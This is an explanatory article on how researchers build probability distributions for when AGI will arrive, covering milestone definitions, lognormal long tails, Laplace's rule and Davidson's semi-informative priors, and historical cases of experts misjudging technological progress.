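# Estimating the Time to AGI: How Researchers Build Probability Distributions from Two Years to Several Decades

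## What a timeline distribution is and why it has a long tail

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No theory predicts when either will arrive, so careful forecasters usually spread probability over many possible dates and often assign some to "never". The result is a timeline distribution, or "timelines" for short.

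In most published distributions, probability rises to a peak within a few years and then falls slowly over several decades. The long tail is the substantial probability on dates far later than the median. With such a tail, a forecaster can expect AGI around 2030 and still see a one-in-ten chance that it won't arrive by the end of 2050.

### Naming the milestone

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster defines the milestone it refers to. By early 2026, some writers were arguing that the best existing models already counted as AGI while others placed AGI decades away, partly because they defined the term differently. Forecasters most often use the following milestones.

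| Milestone | What holds once it has arrived |
|---|---|
| AGI | AI can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
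| Full automation of labour | Machines could take over every occupation completely |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution (authors draw the line differently) |
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI |

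Authors define AGI differently. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) defines it as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, which, read literally, is a higher bar than matching skilled humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, requires only most economically valuable work at or above human level. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so the date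 attributed to him depends on which definition is meant.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute this 69-year gap partly to the extra step of economic deployment and partly to the framing of the questions. They recommend distinguishing three events: a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; products and workflows come to depend on it; and its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be right.

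### Reading the curve

A timeline distribution for a fixed milestone can be described by the cumulative probability F(t), the chance that the milestone arrives by time t. F(t) starts at zero and never falls. The mode is the single most likely arrival date, where F(t) rises most steeply. The Nth percentile is the date by which arrival is N% likely, and the median is the 50th percentile. An 80% interval usually runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving a 10% chance that the milestone comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later or never. The mean, or expected value, is the average of all the dates, weighted by probability.

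The hazard rate is a different kind of number. It is the chance that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before:

hazard in year n = [F(n) − F(n−1)] / [1 − F(n−1)]

The mode, median and mean of a timeline distribution can be more than a decade apart, so it matters which one a forecaster quotes. In a symmetric bell curve, all three are the same.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of AGI within 2 years and a 50% chance within 8, and uses a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The centre of that curve, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, determine the whole distribution. The centre is the logarithm of the median, so μ = ln 8 ≈ 2.08. The 10th percentile of any bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations below its centre, so σ = (ln 8 − ln 2)/1.28 ≈ 1.08. The mode is then e^(μ − σ²), about 2.5 years,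 and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), about 14 years. Because the distribution is symmetric on the logarithmic scale and the 10th percentile is a quarter of the median, the 90th percentile is four times the median, or 32 years.

| Summary of the example | Years from today | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2 | 10% |
| Mode | 2.5 | 14% |
| Median | 8 | 50% |
| Mean | 14 | 71% |
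| 90th percentile | 32 | 90% |
| 95th percentile | 47 | 95% |

Two people who share this distribution can seem to disagree if one reports its mode, or most likely date, as "AGI in about two years" and the other reports its mean as "AGI in over a decade". Both statements mislead, because there is only a 14% chance that AGI arrives by the mode, and it is more likely than not to arrive before the mean. The median of eight years is the safest single number, but it doesn't show the 42% chance that the wait exceeds ten years.

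The mode is the least stable of these summaries. It is the point where probability per calendar year is highest. If the forecaster plots the same beliefs with time on a logarithmic axis, the peak moves from 2.5 years to 8.

Several newspapers confused the mode with the median in January 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had led the writing of a widely read scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The year in its title was the authors' modal year, and their medians were later. When Kokotajlo's group published a new model, the newspapers reported a delay. The AI Futures Project, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), objected that *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others had compared the old mode with a new figure based on median parameters, and had attributed that figure to Kokotajlo when it used the settings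 of his co-author Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved later, from 2028 to December 2030, but the newspapers' comparison also reflected the switch in statistic and forecaster.

### Why the curve leans right

The tail is long partly because uncertain factors multiply. The time to AGI is roughly the distance still to cover divided by the speed of progress, and the speed is itself a product of factors such as investment and research productivity. Suppose the central guess is 8 years and three independent factors are each equally likely to double or halve the wait. The possible waits are then 1 year (one chance in eight), 4 years (three in eight), 16 years (three in eight) and 64 years (one in eight). The shortest wait is only 7 years below the central guess, but the longest is 56 years above it, which raises the average to almost 16 years. With many such factors, the logarithm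 of the waiting time is a sum of many independent terms. Such sums tend towards a bell curve, so the waiting time tends towards a lognormal distribution, which is the main argument for using one. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the factors are independent. If the same event would both cut investment and slow research, the spread is wider still.

When a model multiplies its inputs, a single run with a best guess for each one can also be misleading. The AI Futures Project runs its model many times with randomly drawn inputs, and notes that the median of those runs sometimes differs significantly from the output when every input is set to its median.

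The distribution also has a long tail because a milestone that has not yet been reached cannot arrive before today, but there is no similar limit on how late it can arrive. A symmetric bell curve with the same 10th percentile and median as the example would put about 4% of its probability on dates already past. Its 90th percentile would be 14 years, compared with 32 for the lognormal.

A mixture of distributions can have a long tail even when none of its components does. For example, a forecaster might give 60% to the hypothesis that present methods are enough and 40% to the hypothesis that some unknown discovery is missing. Under the first, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 years. Under the second, it is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 60 years from now. Each distribution is symmetric, but the mixture has a median of just over 8 years, a mean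 of 17 and a 90th percentile of 47.5. The tail comes entirely from the possibility that the favoured hypothesis is wrong, so better data about the speed of present methods would do little to shorten it.

Actual forecasts show the effects of this mixing. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) presents each forecaster's distribution, as of August 2026, for the Automated Coder milestone. Lifland's median was January 2030, two and a half years after his 10th percentile of June 2027, but his 90th percentile was October 2070, more than forty years after the median. A lognormal through the first two dates would have reached 90% around 2040, so his tail is much heavier than a lognormal's. This is partly because the three forecasters combined three extrapolation methods in a weighted mixture, and Lifland then lengthened the result to allow for mistakes and omissions in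 the model. According to the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead made a similar correction. His model results were 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which felt too confident, so he cut them to 60% and 80% and moved the remaining probability to later dates. The update has no calculation that determines how much probability to move, so forecasters have to use their judgement.

The tail is also long because computing power and the research workforce will probably grow more slowly later on. The AI Futures Project gives this slowdown as one reason why a forecast can become less certain when it moves later, since the same uncertainty then spans more calendar years.

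Finally, some probability may belong to "never", because a catastrophe could intervene, societies could decide against building AGI, or AGI could be impossible. The cumulative curve then levels off below 100%, and even a small chance of an infinite wait makes the mean infinite. The median stays finite as long as "never" gets less than half the probability. If "never" gets 5% in the worked example and everything else shrinks in proportion, the median moves only from 8 years to 8.6, but the 90th percentile moves from 32 to 46, and there is no longer a 95th percentile. Forecasters who give medians and percentiles avoid the problem with the mean. Others exclude some possible delays by making the forecast conditional. The August 2026 figures from Lifland and colleagues assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it down. A forecast of what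 will actually happen would have to include those delays, which would all shift probability toward later dates.

The shape of the tail also affects the hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived already. In the worked example, the hazard is about 3% in the first year, rises to nearly 10% in the fourth and fifth, and then falls to about 6% in the twenty-first. A constant hazard with the same median would be 8.3% a year and would move the 90th percentile from 32 years to 27. A falling hazard fits the idea that a long wait suggests the problem is hard, though how much to infer from years without AGI is a separate question.

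### Two forecasts from life

For a decade, Legg had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. In December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, he tried to state that belief more exactly in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). His mode was still about 2025, but his expected value was 2028, because the probability he assigned to the years from 2030 to 2040 raised the average. He denied having grown more pessimistic, since the later average came from including a tail that his single-year prediction had omitted. His 90% credibility region ran from 2018 to 2036.

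He later described the curve as a lognormal with the same mode and mean, and his numbers are consistent with that. A lognormal that starts at the beginning of 2010 and has that mode and mean has a σ of about 0.35 and a median of about 2027. The shortest interval that holds 90% of its probability runs from 2018 to about 2037, within a year or so of the interval he gave. Because σ is so small, the curve is only slightly skewed, and its mean is three years later than its mode.

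In the comments under the post, Carl Shulman questioned this narrow range, asking how Legg could be 90% confident in an 18-year window when similarly knowledgeable people would not agree on it. He cited the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as someone who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use in designing AGI and also thought about trends such as exponential growth in computing power. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he conceded that selection bias was quite likely. Shulman's objection is more convincing than Legg's reply, because agreement within a small circle of like-minded people is weak evidence for excluding everything after 2036, even if the central dates now look remarkably good for a forecast made in 2009.

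Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI soon, but his distribution from January 2026 is far wider. His milestone was TED-AI, which is stricter than Legg's "roughly human level". The curve peaked in 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The AI Futures Project puts his median at the end of 2030. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Measured from the date of the forecast, the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile were roughly one, five and twenty-five years away. Each is about five times the one before, which fits a lognormal with a steeper ratio than the factor of four in the worked example. He gave a 28% chance of arrival during the US presidential term then under way, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later than that. Some people think disagreement among experts calls for a distribution this wide. The changes of mind that made headlines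 were also small compared with the range he thought credible, since every median he stated between November 2020 and January 2026 fell between 2027 and the end of 2030.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since moved his median for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that by late November he saw a more than 50% chance that AI more competent than any human expert would arrive before 2029.

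## What decades without AGI imply about the years ahead

Researchers usually date the field of artificial intelligence to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and building AGI has been one of its central aims ever since. The seventy years of failure provide some evidence about when AGI might arrive. A forecaster can try to estimate a timeline distribution from that record alone, ignoring what AI systems can and cannot do. The forecaster assumes that each year of effort has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, then uses the seventy failures to estimate the probability of success in the next ten years.

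Davidson worked out the most thorough version for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who goes into isolation in 1956 and learns from one message a year how much effort went into AI research and whether AGI exists yet. He asked what such a person should have believed in 2021.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer also works for something that has never happened. Let p be the chance that AGI arrives in any one year of trying, and suppose that before the first attempt every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a known p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p, it is

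∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same integral, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1), the chance of n failures in a row, gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance that the next year fails too, given n failures already. The chance of success next year is therefore 1/(n + 2). After 70 failures, it is 1/72, or about 1.4%.

The chance of m more years without AGI, after n such years, is the product of the yearly chances of failure. This simplifies to (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance that AGI arrives within m years is m/(n + m + 1). With n = 70 and m = 10, this is 10/81, or about 12%. Davidson counted 64 failures to the end of 2020 and 16 years from then to the end of 2036, and got 20%.

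Laplace's rule is too optimistic about the start of AI research. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never go that fast, and people knew this in 1956. The early optimism also inflates today's forecast, because under the rule only the failures so far lower the probability.

### Davidson's four inputs

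Laplace's 1/(n + 2) is the plain fraction of successes in the record after adding two imaginary trials, one success and one failure. Davidson's generalisation lets the forecaster choose these "virtual" observations. It has four inputs: the first-trial probability f, which is the chance of success on the first attempt; the number of virtual successes v, which controls how slowly failures change the forecaster's mind; the start date; and the definition of a trial. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

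1/(1/f + n/v)

With one virtual success the terms cancel as before, and the chance of arrival within m more years is

m/(1/f − 1 + n + m)

Setting f = 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson's best guess was f = 1/300, which gives 10/379, or 2.6%, for n = 70 and m = 10. The table shows the formula's results for several values of f, counting one trial per year from 1956.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Chance by end of 2036, seen from end of 2020 | Chance by end of 2036, seen from end of 2026 | Median remaining wait from end of 2026 |
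|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 20% | 12% | 71 years |
| 1/50 | 17% | 12% | 7.8% | 119 years |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 169 years |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 369 years |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1,069 years |

The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on f, and there is little evidence for any particular value. Davidson looked at groups of comparable projects. He thought the most relevant were ambitious but feasible technologies that an established scientific field was explicitly trying to build. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years, but all of them had succeeded, so he assumed a lower chance of success, 25% in the first 100 years, which corresponds to f = 1/300. Developments that transformed work and society are so rare that they suggest a value below 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in any given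 year, though proving a theorem has little in common with building AGI. If f were much above 1/100, applying the same reasoning to the other transformative technologies now under development would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade.

Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for f. He called all of these arguments fairly weak and thought someone could reasonably choose numbers that differed from his by a factor of three or more. Another concern is that anyone choosing f in 2021 knew the field hadn't succeeded. If they chose a lower value because of this, the formula counts the same failures twice.

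Decades of failure to build AGI are weak evidence for anyone who expected a hard problem, although people often cite them to argue that AGI must be far off. With f = 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the chance of success in the next year from 1/300 to 1/370, a fall of less than a fifth. Under Laplace's rule, they lower it from 1/2 to 1/72. The failures mainly count against people who expected quick success, and a very low forecast today has to come from a low starting estimate.

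The start date matters less. Counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, raises the probability of AGI by 2036, as estimated in 2020, from 4.2% to 4.8% if f is 1/300 and from 8.9% to 12% if f is 1/100. One could also start the count in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. That gives 0.2%, but it treats a year of Stone Age farming as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only about 139 trials, and the probability rose to 3.1%.

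Davidson chose the number of virtual successes by considering how much a run of failures should reasonably lower the yearly chance of AGI. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century of failure follows. With 0.1 virtual successes, the yearly chance falls to 1/1100, which seems too large a drop after an unsurprising result. With one, it halves to 1/200, and with ten, it falls only to 1/110. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

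### The tail, and what a quiet year does

With one virtual success, the chance that the wait exceeds m more years is (1/f − 1 + n)/(1/f − 1 + n + m). For large m, this chance falls only as 1/m, so doubling a long wait roughly halves the chance of exceeding it. Even Laplace's rule, the most optimistic row of the table, leaves a 10% chance that AGI takes more than 639 more years and a 1% chance that it takes more than 7,000. The 90th percentile of the remaining wait is nine times the median, compared with four times in the lognormal example of the previous section. The mean is infinite, even though the model gives no probability to "never", because the average wait is the sum, over every m, of the chance that the wait exceeds m years, and a sum of terms that shrink like 1/m grows without limit.

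Using half a virtual success instead of one makes the tail even heavier. For f = 1/300, the chance that AGI needs more than 10,000 years of effort rises from 3% to 12%. Davidson admitted to having no strong intuitions about probabilities that remote, and this part of the curve comes from the choice of formula.

The same formula determines how a forecaster should react when a year passes without AGI. The general method works for any timeline distribution: delete the part of the curve that covers the years now past, and scale up the rest until it sums to 100%. If F(t) was the original chance of arrival by year t, then after s quiet years it becomes

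[F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)]

In the lognormal example, with its median of 8 years, there was a 33% chance of arrival within 5 years. If those years pass without AGI, 67% of the original probability remains. Half of that falls between year 5 and about year 12.7, which becomes the new median. The median remaining wait has therefore shrunk only from 8 years to 7.7. Other distributions with the same starting median give quite different results.

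| Distribution with a median of 8 years | Median remaining wait after 5 quiet years | New median, counted from the original forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance in every year up to year 16 | 5.5 years | Year 10.5 |
| Lognormal | 7.7 years | Year 12.7 |
| Known constant chance per year | 8 years | Year 13 |
| Unknown constant chance, one virtual success | 13 years | Year 18 |

In the last row, each year without AGI adds a year to the expected wait, so the median date moves two years later for every year that passes. This happens when past failure to build AGI is the forecaster's main source of information about how hard the problem is. A forecaster who uses a lognormal has already built most of that information into the curve.

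Years without AGI also change the weights in a mixture. The earlier mixture put 60% on present methods (AGI within 10 years) and 40% on a missing discovery (10 to 60 years). The chance of five years passing without AGI was 50% under the first hypothesis and 100% under the second. After five such years, the odds therefore move from 3:2 in favour of present methods to 4:3 against, and the median moves from just over year 8 to about year 16. A forecaster who holds such a mixture should expect to change their mind quickly in either direction.

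Davidson reweighted his own models in this way, including one in which AGI is impossible. If impossibility starts with a weight of 20% and the rest goes to a model with f = 1/300, the weight on impossibility rises only to 23% by 2020. If the rest goes to a model with f = 1/10, it rises to 67%, because that model gave AGI a high probability of arriving by then. More initial optimism can therefore produce a lower forecast. The probability of AGI by 2036 is 5.9% with f = 1/10, compared with 7.9% with f = 1/50.

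### Counting research and computation instead of years

Calendar years are a poor measure of research effort when a field is growing fast. Davidson instead counts each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years as one trial. He justifies this with the economist Charles Jones's model of research, in which the level of technology A grows according to dA/dt = δLA^φ. Here L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant and φ, which is below 1, describes how past progress affects the productivity of new research. In the solution to this equation, A is proportional to a fixed power of cumulative research, so 1% more research always raises A by the same percentage. If each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, then the chance is also constant for each 1% rise in cumulative research.

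Davidson set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same forecast as before. Judging by publications, AI research was growing at about 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as roughly two and a half trials. The 64 years to 2020 become about 159 failed trials, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40 new trials. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice the calendar-year result.

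The figure rises further when a trial is defined as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train a single AI system. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 held that record, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. Davidson assumed that computing would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and considered record spending of either $100 million or $100 billion by then. His computation models averaged 11% with the lower spending and 20% with the higher, for a central estimate of 15%. Half of the weight in that average went to models that start counting trials only recently, when training runs first used about as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks. Few trials have failed since then, so failures have lowered these models' estimates only slightly.

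Davidson gave each of the three kinds of trial an initial weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. After reweighting for the failures to 2020, he arrived at these results:

| Estimate | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% |
| Central | 8% | 20% |
| High | 18% | 35% |

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a summary of Davidson's work, gives the probability of AGI on the central curve as about 6% by 2030, 10% by around 2044, 11% by 2050, and 50% by sometime after 2100. The curve flattens partly because Davidson assumed that the research workforce would grow more slowly after 2036 and that spending on computation would stop rising.

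### Does the unit of time matter?

A problem with Laplace's rule is that its results depend on the length chosen for a trial. With yearly trials it gives a 91% chance of AGI in the first decade of research. With two-year trials it gives 83%, and with monthly trials 99%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate the problem with two seismologists who apply the rule to the same data, a decade without an earthquake in their region. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. The other counts ten yearly trials and finds a chance of 11/21, or 52%.

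Sevilla and Erdil's repair treats time as continuous. Events arrive at an unknown average rate λ, and the initial beliefs about λ should be the same whether one measures time in days or in years. Only a distribution proportional to 1/λ meets that condition. When nothing has happened yet, however, it puts so much weight on tiny rates that it makes the event certain never to happen. They therefore add one virtual success, and the chance of t more quiet years after T quiet years becomes

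1/(1 + t/T)

Dividing time into ever shorter trials under Laplace's original rule leads to the same formula.

For AI, with T = 70 and t = 10, it gives a 12.5% chance of arrival, compared with 12.3% from yearly trials and 11.1% from trials a decade long. The choice of unit therefore hardly matters now, though it would have mattered a great deal in 1960. The formula still has the larger problem that its median remaining wait always equals the time already elapsed, so after 70 years of trying the forecaster expects 70 more. Davidson shows how such reasoning can go wrong with the example of a building that has stood for one month, which nobody would expect to come down a month later. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their rule does badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is short, and that a prior which includes such knowledge is better. Davidson's method avoids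 the problem with units because he fixes the chance of success over a period, such as 10% in the first 20 years, and derives f from that, so shorter trials get a smaller f.

### Is a constant chance absurd?

Many readers first object that AGI can't have been as likely in 1957 as in 2027. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the Epoch AI summary, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, called the assumption nonsense and the conclusions worthless. The commenter argued that the first attempts at any invention have practically no chance, and that success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. Another commenter replied that Thomas Edison tested thousands of materials for his light bulb's filament, that any test might have succeeded, and that carbonised cotton would have worked had he tried it first. The critic answered that Edison's tests followed almost a century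 of work on electric lighting, and that no amount of effort in ancient Greece would have produced a bulb.

The critic is right about the history, but accounting for it changes the forecast only modestly. Davidson also built models in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so that its chance is close to zero at first and rises for decades. He kept the chance of success in the first century at about 25%. As of 2020, the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 was then 5.4% with two required achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, compared with 4.2% in the simple model. Versions in which the steps had to happen in sequence also gave results within a factor of two. The results are similar because none of these models contains information about how many steps remain, so they all allow for the possibility that only one is left after several decades.

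The method's main weakness is that it records only whether AGI exists at the end of each year, so a year of stagnation and a year of enormous gains both count as one failure. Suppose a forecaster knew that AGI still required three independent achievements, each attempted without success for 64 years. Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036, so the chance of all three is 0.8%. Knowing that the last obstacle was about to fall would raise the forecast just as sharply. The method also barely responds to how AGI is defined, and Davidson conceded that his way of choosing f might not reflect small changes in the definition.

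### What the method is still good for

Davidson wrote that his approach is of little use when forecasters can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, or when its completion would have clear precursors. In 2021 he thought AI's visible shortcomings were a reason to lower his figures for the next few years, and suggested doing so by assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025. This reduces his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%, partly because it leaves eleven years for AGI to arrive instead of sixteen. The 4.6% figure is not a complete forecast, because far more evidence about AI capabilities is available in 2026.

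The method does help with the tail of the distribution. If current AI techniques prove insufficient and AGI requires a discovery that nobody can yet describe, there is no trend to extrapolate, and it is reasonable to assume a small, slowly falling chance of AGI each year. A forecaster who combines several scenarios can use the method for this one.

It also shows how strong the other evidence must be to support a higher probability. A probability of 4.6% is odds of about 1 to 21. Someone who starts there and now gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2036 must think that the AI capabilities they have seen are about 21 times as probable if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Growth in research and computation can't contribute to this likelihood ratio, since Davidson's figure already includes it. With yearly trials alone, a forecaster who starts from Laplace's 12% needs a ratio of only 7,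 while one who starts from f = 1/1000 needs more than 100.

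## Why scientific progress is hard to anticipate: the historical record

Calculations from elapsed time leave out the judgement of the people doing the work, but forecasters cannot rely on those people to know when a breakthrough is close. Experts have dismissed technologies that arrived within a few years, and AI researchers have promised human-level machines that had still not appeared decades later.

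### Three famous misjudgements

Wilbur and Orville Wright made the first powered aeroplane flights in 1903. In a speech in Paris in 1908, Wilbur said he had told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) uses this remark in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* as evidence that even the inventors of a technology may not foresee it. *Failures in technology forecasting?* (Aird, 2020) checks this story and several others like it. The only evidence for the remark is Wilbur's own account seven years later, and he may have embellished it, misremembered it or originally said it in a moment of frustration. The brothers also kept working on their aircraft, which suggests they did not really expect to wait fifty years.

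According to *The Times*, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association on 11 September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints the passage with a similar report from *Nature*, and the same word appears in a news agency report printed two days after the speech, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933). The quotation is therefore reliable, but Rutherford was discussing a particular process, in which a new accelerator fired protons at atoms. On average, the machine used more energy than the reactions released, and he was right that nobody would get useful power that way.

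Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, was irritated by Rutherford's dismissal and soon thought of another process. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If a neutron splits a nucleus and the fragments include more than one new neutron, the reaction can sustain itself. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* that Szilard had this idea the next morning, but Aird points out that Ord's footnote describes the date as disputed. Aird also finds Rutherford's error less surprising because the dismissal prompted the discovery. A commenter replied, seemingly correctly, that this makes technology look even less predictable, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his remark to have that effect.

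The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford knew neutrons might release atomic energy and publicly dismissed the idea to try to delay a terrible weapon. However, *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 newspaper item, describes him as already doubtful that anyone could harness the atom, nine years before the neutron was discovered. Sincere scepticism explains his dismissal at least as well.

In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction in uranium was a "remote possibility". When asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. In December 1942, at the University of Chicago, Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor. Yudkowsky describes Fermi as 90% confident that a chain reaction was impossible, which is the same estimate. Things with a 10% chance should happen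 one time in ten, so this case alone can't show that Fermi judged badly. But it does show that a leading nuclear physicist lacked the decisive information less than four years before he succeeded. Yudkowsky also recalls a 1940 statement by Fermi that nuclear power was fifty years away, but Yudkowsky had lost the citation, so that story deserves little weight.

These cases are a poor guide to how often experts are wrong, because writers chose them for being mistakes. Suppose historians had records of 1,000 confident dismissals of new technologies. If experts were wrong 1% of the time, there would be ten mistakes to find, and if they were wrong 99% of the time, there would be 990. Either way, someone looking for a few striking examples would find them. Aird therefore considers the anecdotes almost equally probable under both hypotheses, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. A fairer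 test starts with forecasts chosen before anyone knows which came true. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) does this by scoring predictions from a single well-known book. The anecdotes still show that a technology can succeed within a few years of a leading expert dismissing it.

### Why there may be no agreed warning

Yudkowsky's essay argues that there will be no clear, generally accepted sign that AGI is near before it exists. He cites a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students sitting alone reacted 75% of the time, but only 10% reacted when two actors in the room pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people in a group fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argues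 that no achievement in AI can play this role because people will always be able to dispute what it means.

Progress is hard to anticipate partly because an impressive achievement can mean either that AI has become more general or that the task was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky thinks that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine can play excellent chess without general intelligence. He took the Go program AlphaGo more seriously because its methods were less specific to the game, but he accepted that nobody knew whether its success meant AGI was ten years away.

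Forecasters also can't count the remaining obstacles when nobody has identified them, even after a breakthrough removes one. To know that AGI is decades away, someone would have to know which ideas are missing and how hard they are to find. Yudkowsky expects people to learn this only when the problem is nearly solved.

A missing idea can look much the same to experts ten years before its discovery as one year before. Suppose 95% of experts would say "I don't see how to do it" fifty years before a discovery, and 85% would still say so two years before. Hearing an expert say this then favours the longer wait by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, so the statement, though true and sincere, contains almost no information about the date.

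Experts also tend to judge difficulty by their present tools. In 2017 Yudkowsky asked how many years earlier the whole field could do no more with neural networks than a single computer science graduate could now do in a week. The most common answer he got was five years. Researchers at the frontier always find their work hard, because they spend their time on what is only just possible. Rutherford made a similar error if he meant his remark about protons to cover every possible process. A breakthrough also depends on the most advanced group in the field, and most experts don't know everything that group knows.

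*Technology Forecasting*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, argues that pessimists sometimes examine only one route to a technology and overlook the alternatives, even though just one route needs to work. If five independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Optimists make the opposite mistake when they overlook that a technology may need several advances at once, as in the earlier example of three required achievements.

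The philosopher Karl Popper described a more basic limit in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that we can't predict our future knowledge by rational methods, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it. His argument applies to the content of a discovery more than to its date, so a forecaster can still estimate how often discoveries of a certain kind occur, as Davidson did for mathematical conjectures.

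At a conference, Yudkowsky tried to find out whether experts who thought AGI was far off had a model of future progress. He asked a panel to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist named high scores on Winograd schemas, which are sentences containing a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. The best systems scored 50% to 60%, and the panellist did not expect them to reach 80% to 90%. A few months later, a new method reached about 70%, which did not disprove the prediction but closed much of the gap. Yudkowsky's point was that the panel became far more tentative when he asked for something specific. If experts can't say what AI will still be unable to do in two years, they have little basis for confident predictions about the next ten.

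Yudkowsky's argument has held up well in some respects. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an undated explainer, notes that AI has passed several proposed warning signs, including chess, Go and the Turing test, without general agreement that AGI was imminent. In 2017 he imagined that sceptics shortly before AGI would still be pointing out that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a truly sensible conversation. AI now does both, and people still disagree about whether AGI already exists or is decades away. But this disagreement is poor evidence that AGI is close, because we would also expect it if AGI were far off.

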